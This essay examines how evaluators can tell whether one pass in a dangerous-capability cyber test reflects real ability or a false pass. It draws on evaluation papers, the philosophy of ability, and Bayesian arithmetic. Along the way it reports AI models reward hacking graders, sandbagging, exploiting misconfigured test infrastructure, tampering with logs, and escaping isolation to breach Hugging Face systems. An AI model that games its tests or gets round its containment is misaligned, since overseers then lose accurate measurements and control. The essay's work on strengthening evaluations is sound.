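# Verifying That a Single Dangerous Capability Success Is Genuine

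## Dangerous capability tests and the single success

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. When a model fails a dangerous task many times and then passes once, the result is hard to interpret. The pass may reveal an ability that nobody had seen in the model before, or it may come from a fault in the test.

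*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses the tests to make decisions. The company first identifies plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, and the abilities that would take. Testers then assemble a suite of tasks to stand in for those abilities. The company also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which misuse could occur, and ties each one to a measurable score on the suite. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. More generally, a capability threshold is a level at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop.

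The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, notes that consequential decisions about developing and deploying AI depend on such assessments, and calls the science behind them nascent.

### One task, fifty attempts

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. CAISI explains that competitors must exploit vulnerable software or investigate files to find a secret string, the "flag", and submit it. The format makes scoring easy, because a long random string is hard to obtain without reaching the place where it is stored.

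In an invented example, a developer has a new model a few weeks from release and wants to know whether it can break into a badly maintained company server. The testers set up a target machine that runs a web application with a security flaw. They put the flag, a string of 32 random characters, in a file that only the machine's administrator should be able to read. The model is supposed to find the flaw, use it to get onto the machine as an ordinary user, gain administrator rights, and open the file.

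A language model only produces text, so the testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Here the scaffold provides a command line on a second machine, runs each command the model writes and returns the output to the model. In the instructions, the testers name the target, state which machines are in bounds and tell the model to submit the flag. The model also has internet access, because a real attacker would have it.

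An attempt is one run of the model on the task, from the instruction to the final submission. Each attempt starts with fresh copies of both machines, and the model has no memory of earlier attempts. The scaffold saves a full transcript, which includes the instructions, any reasoning the model writes out, and every command and output. A grader then decides whether the attempt passes. Some graders are people or other AI models, but this one is a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the flag.

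A model fails in its first 49 attempts to attack a web application. In some attempts it refuses to attack anything. In others it uses its whole budget on the wrong part of the application, or finds the flaw but can't exploit it. On the 50th attempt it submits the correct 32-character string, the grader returns a pass, and the results table shows 1 success out of 50 before anyone has opened the transcript.

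The testers ran 50 attempts as part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Elicitation can go well beyond repetition. In one set of cyber tests in 2026, AISI gave models open internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour, to reach the models' underlying capabilities. The public doesn't get models in that condition, but a test under ordinary conditions could miss what a determined attacker would eventually find.

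### Why the one pass seems to outweigh the 49 failures

The claim that a model can break into a particular machine means that at least one way of running the model gets it in, so one success is enough to establish it. To refute the claim, testers would have to try every prompt, tool and budget, which nobody can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system successfully completes a task, this "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". A success sets a lower bound on what the system can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance.

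Their main example comes from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows (bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory). Another team, Project Naptime, then built a better scaffold, the software around the model. With that change alone, the same model exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The case is old for this field, but the effect persists. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast frontier AI appears to advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it states how the testers elicited the capability.

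So the 49 failures in the example are weaker evidence than they look. An attacker might train away the refusals, and the exhausted budgets show that the budget was too small for the route the model took. If the testers had stopped one attempt earlier, they would have recorded 0 out of 49 and might well have reported that the model could not do the task. Shah and colleagues warn against this inference. They call it "naive" to argue that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model if its own testers cannot, since a bad actor may put in more effort.

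A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a system could do this when it recognises a test for hacking ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability, but can set an upper bound only if the model cooperates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on statistical grounds. If a harmful behaviour is rare enough, testing on anything like today's budgets cannot certify that it is absent, even if every result is clean. This argument applies only if the behaviour is that rare, which current evidence does not rule out.

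Testers already read their results this way. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Despite the seven incomplete attempts, AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

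The same model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, built around the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date, but it doesn't prove that the first test was too weak, because the model had changed.

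### A formal model with no false positives

The asymmetry holds when the model really solved the task, but the testers know only that the grader marked the attempt as a pass. Barnett and Thiergart's argument starts with a system that "successfully completes a task", and after attempt 50 it is uncertain whether the pass reflects such a success.

The best-known way of putting the lower-bound idea into mathematics skips the same step.

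 Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale, $y$, and order tests along it by the severity that each can detect. A model has a true level of danger, $y_t$, which nobody observes directly. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test comes out positive. A function $r(y)$ gives the sensitivity of the tests: the rate at which they detect that a model attains level $y$, leaving aside any tests for higher levels. The probability that the estimate comes out at or below some level $y$ is then

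$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If test sensitivity is a constant $k$, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold $y^*$ is $1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}$. For a model two units above the threshold, the tests detect the crossing about 63% of the time when $k$ is 0.5 and 98% of the time when $k$ is 2. In the paper's illustrations, the weaker of two test programmes misses the crossing in just under 10% of cases, rising to about 40% when testing becomes sparse shortly above the threshold.

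All of these errors make the estimate too low, because the theorem assumes that a model automatically fails any test for a level of danger above its true level. A model that has not crossed the threshold therefore has zero probability of appearing to have crossed it. Bova and colleagues say they made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they call relaxing it a useful extension. They grant that false positives are plausible in real evaluations, and in a footnote they treat the current estimate as a lower bound only on the assumption that testers have ruled out false positives.

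The omission matters more here than it would for an average because the estimate is a maximum, so one false pass on a severe test is enough to set it, however many other tests the AI fails. In the version of the model that follows AI progress over time, the estimate also never falls, and testers can ignore new tests for anything less severe. If attempt 50 were a false pass, it would still count indefinitely.

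### Other explanations for attempt 50

A success is genuine, roughly, if the model solved the task within the rules and through the ability the test is meant to measure. The transcript of attempt 50 might show something else. Grader error would explain the pass if a set-up mistake had left the file open to every visitor and the grader still counted the string as proof of a break-in. In grader exploitation, also called reward hacking, the model would have attacked the grading program and taken the string from there. Training-data contamination is possible if the testers reused a published task and its flag, and the model had memorised them. In a solution leak, the model would have come across the answer during the attempt, in an online write-up or a leftover file. Human help could be as slight as a hint that a tester typed while restarting a stuck attempt. Finally, the model could not realistically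 have guessed 32 random characters, but it might have guessed the administrator's password by luck.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) reports that every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Most of these attempts may fail. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that models had succeeded by cheating in a fraction of 1% of CAISI's past test records on some benchmarks and in 4.8% on another, and they gave these figures as lower bounds. Rates this low would hardly affect a result of 40 passes out of 50, but they are of the same order as 1 pass out of 50, or 2%.

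### What depends on the answer

If attempt 50 is genuine and the ability crosses a threshold, the developer must reduce the risk before releasing the model. Shah and colleagues list the main options: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to vetted users, and tightening security to prevent theft of the model. Any of these may delay the release. Some policies also provide for halting training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed that developers decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be for them to consider it too risky to train further or deploy.

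If the pass is false, all of that responds to an ability the model has not shown. The release is delayed, legitimate users such as network defenders lose access to a useful tool, and people may take the same testers' next warning less seriously. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures can turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared.

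It is also convenient to believe that a success is a false alarm. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, in which people dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, often under a tight deadline. New tests designed to justify the dismissal can further distort the estimate of danger. The developer in the example faces this risk because its release is a few weeks away and it can cite 49 failures as a reason to dismiss the one success.

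## What makes a success genuine

The developer in the example has one pass, 49 failures and a release date. To argue from the pass to the conclusion that its model can break into company servers, it needs four premises:

1. The grader recorded a pass.
2. The model really solved the task.
3. The model solved it through its own ability and within the test's conditions.
4. Solving this task shows the dangerous ability.

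A success is genuine if premises 1 to 3 are true. Premise 4 connects a genuine success to the harm that worries the testers, and it can be false even if nothing went wrong in the test. Two people who disagree about attempt 50 may be disputing different premises, so evidence that settles one premise may not help settle the other.

### From the record to a solved task

Premise 1 may be false even if the results table shows a pass. The table is a file, and a model that is good at breaking into computers might be able to alter it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations tried to tamper with logs while working out how to get cheats past the scorer. A grader that is itself an AI model might also pass a submission on one reading and fail it on the next. Both problems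 have fairly simple remedies. Testers can keep the record on a machine that the agent can't reach, and they can run the grader again on the saved submission.

It is harder to tell from the record whether the model really solved the task. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a test as sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and as complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Neither property is worth much alone, since a test can be complete by passing everything or sound by passing nothing. An argument from a single pass depends on soundness, because incompleteness only causes a test to fail outputs that meet the goal.

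The grader in the example is sound for checking whether a model submitted the right string, but not for checking whether it broke in, which is what the testers want to know. A model could submit the right string without breaking in, for instance by finding a copy in a leftover file.

The testers can check premise 2 without a sound grader. Soundness concerns every output that could pass, but they only have to find out whether this one met the goal. The transcript lists the commands, and the target machine's logs should show whether an ordinary visitor gained administrator access. Checking takes a person's time, but with one pass in 50 attempts there is only one transcript to read.

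### Sosa's archer

Even if the check confirms that the model got onto the machine and opened the file, the model may deserve no credit for the result. In *Knowing full well*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2009) calls a performance accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it succeeds because it is competent. He developed these terms for a theory of knowledge, in which knowledge at its basic level is apt belief.

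Sosa's usual example is an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. A review of Sosa's later book *Epistemic Explanations* describes a shot that is accurate and adroit but not apt. The archer shoots skilfully, an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, and another wind blows it back, so the arrow hits because of the winds.

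Attempt 50 could go wrong in the same way. If the model typed a password at random and it happened to be the administrator's, the attempt was accurate but not adroit. Suppose instead that the model wrote a working exploit for the flaw, but an unrelated fault restarted the server before the exploit could run. The server came back with the wrong settings and showed the file to every visitor, so the model simply read the flag. That attempt was skilful and successful, but it is still a false pass because the model would have got the flag without the exploit.

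In a footnote, Sosa explains that the windblown shot can still display the archer's skill because its angle, direction and speed at release would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. Testers can apply the same idea by running the exploit from the transcript against a fresh copy of the server. If it works, the model has shown the skill they were testing for, even though the pass on attempt 50 was false.

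I don't think a success rate of one in 50 implies that the success was luck, and most accounts of ability don't require that conclusion.

The model may have found the right part of the application by chance and then worked out the exploit for itself. In that case, the exploit still explains how it got the flag. In the guessed-password case, the model got the flag entirely by chance. Other cases fall in between, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) suggests that control over an action comes in degrees.

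Another objection to premise 3 is that no model solves anything without assistance. *From Grind to Grasp* defines assistance as a change in the task input that reduces the work needed to reach a target, or improves performance within a fixed budget of work. Under this definition, both a hint that a tester types in mid-attempt and a well-written prompt are assistance, so hardly any success would count if all assistance were disqualifying.

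Testers can settle which help counts by fixing the conditions before they start. Any help they declare is part of the test, and the result applies to the model with that help. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, similarly treat prompts and scaffolding as background conditions of the evaluation, though they think a very complex scaffold effectively creates a new model. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone. An undeclared hint therefore invalidates the claim that the model broke in by itself. The model might still be able to break in with a skilled person's help, but that would need its own test.

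### Reliable, realistic, and by the expected route

A genuine success need not be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably still has the ability to make it. Reliable success can also come from something other than the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels. Even if he did this every day, it would not be evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, if attempt 50 succeeded because of a fault in the set-up, running the same set-up again might reproduce the fault.

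A success can be genuine even if the test is unrealistic. A model that breaks into an undefended practice server has really broken into it, just as Claude Mythos Preview really completed AISI's simulated attack with no defenders present. Harding and Sharadin use the term "ecological validity" for how closely a test resembles the setting where somebody will use the ability. The same practice server could be a fair model of a small firm with no security staff but a poor model of a bank.

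Whether the model took the expected route matters least of the three. Suppose the testers planted one flaw in the web application and the model got in through another they had overlooked. If the machine was in bounds, this is still a genuine break-in, and perhaps a more impressive one than the one they planned.

An unexpected route is a problem when it bypasses the ability in question. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another largely by using three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built to defeat those rules. But Harding and Sharadin also say that if a rule of thumb gave the right answer on every vase, it would be fair to credit Kevin with the ability. The test of an unexpected route is therefore whether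 it would work on the other targets that the claim covers. An exploit for a common mistake might work on many badly maintained servers, but a trick that depends on how the testers named their files won't.

### What the solved task stands for

A critic can accept everything so far and still dispute premise 4, that solving this task shows the dangerous ability. Harding and Sharadin's Kevin might be tested only on vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results would be evidence about Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase were similar enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this point to danger.

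According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the significance of a dangerous capability evaluation depends on whether the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions that a real path to harm would involve.

The best reply is to make a smaller claim. Attempt 50, if genuine, shows that the model can break into this kind of server with these tools when nobody is defending it. Any broader claim needs an argument connecting this success to the broader capability. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, and that conclusions become unreliable when evaluators leave the connection between performance and capability implicit. It offers an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators can document and justify their modelling decisions.

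The smaller claim can still be alarming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a narrow capability can matter a lot if it acts through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can combine into effective action. A critic who says "it only broke into a practice server" has shown that the evidence is limited, but this doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Does one genuine success prove a capability?

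Barnett and Thiergart hold that a successful completion conclusively establishes the capability, since a model that has done a task must be able to do it.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing something once shows that you are able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Kenny denies that this player is able to hit the bull, so he rejects the principle that whoever performs an action is able to perform it. Alfred Mele distinguishes two senses of ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but intentional ability requires some control over the outcome. On this view, Barnett and Thiergart are right about simple ability, but a tester who worries about attackers usually wants to know about something closer to intentional ability.

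Harding and Sharadin define a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across a range of relevant tasks, the model reliably does the thing when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing it.

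Changing the input can test whether a model is trying to do a task. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 will give the right answer. If 23 is changed to 24, it will presumably still give 57, which would show that it wasn't adding. When a model is trying to do a task, its output should change if the task changes in a relevant way and stay the same if only the wording changes.

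Unlike a simple count, this analysis excludes refusals from the 50 attempts, because the model wasn't trying. If 20 of the 49 failures were refusals, the record becomes 1 success in 30 tries, or about 3%, which isn't reliable by most standards. Even 30 out of 30 wouldn't fully meet the definition, which requires success across a range of servers, because all of the attempts were on one server. But the definition requires only that the model succeed reliably under some set of conditions, so one genuine success is a good reason to look for those conditions.

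Harding and Sharadin consider a difficult case for their definition, a model trained so perfectly that it never tries to do something harmful, whatever the prompt. We might want to say that the model has lost the ability to do harm, but the definition could imply that it still has it. This may be the right result for a dangerous capability evaluation anyway, if someone who obtained the model could undo the training.

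Several machine learning papers also emphasise reliability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as consistent behaviour across similar conditions, which no single sample can establish. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, $\delta$, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Since $\delta$ can be any value above 0 and up to 1, someone still has to choose it, and for dangerous abilities the choice should depend on the attacker.

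### Two attackers

Take an attacker who can retry freely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 64% after 50 attempts and 95% after 150. One pass in 50 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, so these figures are illustrative, but they show how a model that usually fails can still be dependable for an attacker who can keep trying. Barnett and Thiergart's view is close to correct for this attacker, who needs little more than a genuine success that can happen again.

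In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin allow the required level of reliability to vary with the capability. For hate speech, for example, a single set of circumstances that brings it out may be worrying enough. Under their definition, we can also count a program that reruns the model 150 times as one of the background conditions, and with that program the model succeeds reliably.

The number of retries has to be limited. Harding and Sharadin describe a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and produces text at random. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write anything, including the flag, and so would count as capable. *From Grind to Grasp* avoids this by defining capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work. If the flag consists of letters and digits, there are more than $10^{57}$ possible strings, which is too many for any attacker to try.

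The attacker also has to be able to retry easily and recognise success. Both conditions are plausible for a break-in on an unmonitored server, but much less so for a novice who has 50 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, and must spend weeks testing each to find out which.

Some attackers get only one chance, for example because a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then lock them out. In that case, a model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly fail, and Harding and Sharadin's verdict that it lacks the capability seems right. A developer might still refuse to accept a 2% chance of a terrible outcome, but that is a judgement about risk, which the developer should be able to make without claiming that the model is good at the task.

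### Invalid passes that still count for something

OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1, which reports on the model's safety testing, describes a capture-the-flag challenge whose target failed to start because of a fault in the test. An early version of the model, o1-preview, still obtained the flag by exploiting a weakness in the test infrastructure, which OpenAI had misconfigured.

The string was correct, so premise 1 holds. The pass provides no evidence about the intended challenge, because the software that the model was supposed to attack wasn't running. But the model diagnosed an unfamiliar system and used an opening that nobody had pointed out to it, so the pass wasn't luck in the way that a guessed password is. In Sosa's terms, the attempt was apt if the aim was to get the flag by any means, but it didn't succeed if the aim was to exploit the intended flaw. Carter argues in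 *Exercising Abilities* that one can exercise an ability to do one thing by doing something entirely different, so the model may still have exercised a relevant ability even though it failed to do the set task.

This case shows that the model was resourceful around a badly secured system in 2024, but it is weak evidence about well-secured ones. OpenAI had left the opening by mistake. The company called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, though it noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its original goal proved impossible.

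OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cyber evaluations, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents were involved during the period under investigation. They developed a universal cheat for the ExploitGym evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats.

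Any pass obtained by such a cheat should be removed from the ExploitGym results, because it doesn't show that the agents solved the set problems. But the break-in itself is stronger evidence that these agents could find and exploit weaknesses in working systems than a valid pass would have been. Hugging Face's systems were real and nobody had built them to be broken into, so the objection that a practice target proves little about real ones doesn't apply.

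The incident is evidence about those agents in those conditions. OpenAI says that the main driver was a highly capable research model available only inside the company, and that the models were running under reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that one copy of a public model could do the same. It does show that the agents would attack systems outside their task without being asked to, which a score leaves out. The incident is therefore evidence about both what the agents can do and what they tend to do, which are separate questions.

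A model's attempts to exploit security flaws or break out of its test environment are valuable warnings, even though they are useless as scores. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were doing both.

When testers find that a pass is invalid, they should correct the score and then ask what the pass is genuine evidence of. If the transcript suggests another dangerous ability, they can write that down as a separate claim and check it against the same four premises, starting with whether the record is accurate.

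## How likely a single pass is to be false

The testers can estimate how far to trust the pass on attempt 50 from two numbers, before anyone reads the transcript. The first, $a$, is the chance that any one attempt ends in a genuine success. The second, $e$, is the false-pass rate, which is the share of attempts without a genuine success that the grader passes anyway. It includes false passes from every cause, such as a broken grader or a leaked answer.

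Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, with $a$ at 10% and $e$ at 0.5%. It genuinely succeeds 10,000 times, and the grader wrongly passes 450 of the other 90,000 attempts, so about 96% of the passes are genuine. Now suppose a weaker model takes the same test, with $a$ at 0.1% and $e$ unchanged. It genuinely succeeds 100 times, and the grader wrongly passes about 500 of the other 99,900 attempts, so only about 17% of the passes are genuine.

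The same division gives the general formula, which is a case of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)e}$$

The denominator adds the two ways of getting a pass. When both numbers are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio. If $a$ equals $e$, a pass is about as likely to be false as genuine. So a false-pass rate of 0.5% is excellent for a task the model usually solves, but poor for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Dangerous capability evaluations often test abilities at the edge of what a model can do, where $a$ is low.

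The formula assumes that the grader passes every genuine success. If it rejects some, false passes make up a larger share of all passes, so a pass is weaker evidence. With $a$ at 1% and $e$ at 0.5%, a pass is 67% likely to be genuine. If the grader rejects half the genuine successes, this falls to 50%.

For a model with no ability, $a$ is zero and every pass is false. As with an attacker's retries, the chance of at least one false pass in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 0.5%, that is about 22% for 50 attempts and 63% for 200. The attempts needn't be on the same task, so a developer that runs 40 dangerous tasks five times each will probably see a pass even if its model can't do any of them.

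### Why a late pass is more suspect

The 49 failures before attempt 50 matter because the testers don't know $a$, and each failure is evidence that it is low. If they knew $a$ and $e$, they could ignore the failures, because the attempts are independent and a model with a 2% chance of success still has a 2% chance on the 50th. The failures are much weaker evidence about $e$, which depends largely on how the test is built. Each further failure therefore lowers the estimated chance of a genuine success but barely changes that of a false pass, so the eventual pass is more likely to be false.

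*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models in mathematics, proves a version of this. In a common training method, a model answers each problem many times and is then trained on an answer that passed. Proposition 3.1 shows that when the first pass comes on attempt $N$, the expected probability that this pass is false rises strictly with $N$.

The proof assumes that $e$ is the same for every problem, that the grader never rejects a correct solution, and that every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The total chance of a pass is $\rho = a+(1-a)e$, so the probability of $N-1$ failures and then a pass is $\rho(1-\rho)^{N-1}$. Dividing this probability for a long run of $N_1$ attempts by that for a shorter run of $N_2$ gives $(1-\rho)^{N_1-N_2}$, which gets smaller as $a$ gets larger. The extra failures therefore shift belief towards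 low values of $a$, where a larger share of passes are false.

Under these assumptions, the expected probability works out to a simple expression:

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{one pass in }N)=\frac{Ne}{1+Ne}$$

Here $Ne$ is the expected number of false passes from a model with no ability. If $e$ is 0.5%, a pass on the first attempt has a 0.5% chance of being false. The chance rises to about 5% for one pass in ten attempts, 20% for one in 50 and 50% for one in 200.

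So attempt 50 looks 80% likely to be genuine, but this figure depends heavily on the assumption that every value of $a$ is equally likely. Under that assumption, the model is as likely to break in 95% of the time as 5% of the time, which few testers would believe about a hard task. Suppose they start with even odds that the model has no ability at all, and treat every value of $a$ as equally likely if it has some. The chance that attempt 50 is genuine drops to about 7%, because a model with some ability would usually have passed far more than once in 50 attempts under this assumption, so a faulty test explains the lone pass much better. If they instead start with even odds between no ability and a 2% success rate, the chance is about 52%.

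The same record and the same grader give 7%, 52% or 80%, depending on what the testers believed beforehand. Someone who wants to dismiss the pass or raise the alarm can choose a starting assumption that supports doing so. The calculation still shows that a pass alone doesn't prove the capability is real, but it can't replace reading the transcript. Even a 7% chance that a model can break into company servers justifies the time that takes.

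### Late passes in mathematics and programming

Rao and colleagues also tested their prediction by experiment. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, write up to eight answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems. An automatic grader compared each final answer with a reference answer. The researchers then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, and picked 100 passing answers at random from each group. Three people with doctorates in mathematics judged these answers without knowing which group each came from.

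| Attempts needed | Passes judged false |
|---|---|
| 2 (one passed, one failed) | 28% |
| 3–4 (the first two failed) | 35% |
| 5–8 (the first four failed) | 49% |

With 100 answers in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Two AI judges, each marking 1,000 passes per group, found the same upward trend at much lower rates. The rate rose from 6.7% to 12.6% with one judge and from 11.8% to 24.4% with the other. Testers who rely on an AI judge to catch false passes might therefore see the trend but underestimate how many passes are false.

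These rates don't carry over to a cyber test. The problems were mathematical, the model was small, and the grader checked only the final answer. Rao and colleagues also count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a false positive, because they don't want to train a model on lucky guesses. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a working exploit is a real break-in even if the reasoning behind it was clumsy. The direction of the trend is more likely to carry over than its size.

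In a second experiment in the paper, the researchers deliberately created false passes by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0, so that the grader would reward a wrong answer on those problems. When a model had 16 attempts at each problem, it produced an answer matching a corrupted reference in 28.1% of samples. With two attempts, it did so in only 4.3%, because it had fewer chances to hit on the wrong answer that the grader would accept.

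Earlier research on programming found the same thing. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied having a model write solutions until one passes a set of tests. They used two collections of short programming tasks, each with a standard set of tests and a much more thorough one, and counted a solution as a false positive if it passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. One such program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

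The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. Stroebl and colleagues explain that models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes were mostly on hard tasks, where false positives were more likely. Weaker models also produced more false positives. The share rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not find out why.

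Their explanation concerns a collection of tasks, but it also applies to the developer in the example, who has only one, because 49 failures are a sign that this task is one of the hard ones for this model. It applies even more directly to a developer looking through a whole suite for surprising results. Much of the effect that Stroebl and colleagues measured came from tasks with poor tests, so a task with one late pass is a good place to look for a weak grader.

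Stroebl and colleagues conclude that it is often best to stop after a few attempts. When the harm from a false positive was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. This advice is meant for someone who will use the first passing program without checking it, so each extra attempt risks putting a bug into use. It doesn't suit safety testers, who can check a pass before acting on it and may miss a real ability if they stop early.

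The proof holds $e$ fixed, which probably makes late passes look more reliable than they are. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that real false-pass rates vary with the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have done so. If models cheat more when they can't solve a task honestly, $e$ is highest where $a$ is lowest, and a lone pass on a hard task is more likely to be false than the formula implies.

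Counting refusals as failures causes the opposite error, because it overstates the chance that the pass is false. If leaving refusals out reduces $N$ from 50 to 30, the flat-assumption estimate of the chance that the pass on attempt 50 is false falls from 20% to 13%.

### Measuring the false-pass rate

The 0.5% used so far is an assumption. To measure $e$, testers need attempts that they know contain no genuine success, and the surest way to get them is to make the task impossible. $a$ is then zero, so the total pass rate $a+(1-a)e$ equals $e$.

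Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this for programming. They took tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain whole numbers in a given range. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told models to follow the written instructions if the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by disobeying that instruction. They call the pass rate the "cheating rate".

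The results varied widely with the task. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. It passed 54% in another set, where the altered tests contradicted each other as well as the instructions. On short programming puzzles with a single altered test, it passed 2.9%.

Cheating rates depended just as much on the conditions. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to implement the function and pass all the tests, but only 1% of the time under stricter instructions to stop and point out any test that was wrong. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating on the software repairs fell to near zero, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback on which tests had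 failed, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks.

$e$ therefore depends on both the model and the grader, and testers have to measure it with the same model, instructions, tools and number of submissions as in the real test. A rate borrowed from a published benchmark could be off by a factor of ten or more.

Impossible tasks also miss some kinds of false pass. The altered tests in ImpossibleBench catch models that exploit the grader, but an honest solution with a subtle bug is unlikely to pass them, so they miss the kind of false pass that was the main problem for Stroebl and colleagues. They also can't catch a model that finds the published answer online, because the altered tasks have no correct answer. An altered task may also turn out to be possible to pass. Zhong and colleagues had an AI model write the alterations, then tested the original correct solutions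 and empty ones on the software repair tasks. In one set, one or the other passed on 8.8% of the altered tasks, and the researchers removed those tasks.

For the company server in the example, testers could build two controls. In the first, they would leave the flag off the target machine while the grader still checks for it. The model could then pass only by getting the flag from somewhere else, such as the grading program or the scaffold. In the second, they would leave the flag in place and repair the planted flaw. A pass could then mean that the flag is in a file anyone can read, but testers would have to examine it, because the model might have found a second flaw and genuinely broken in.

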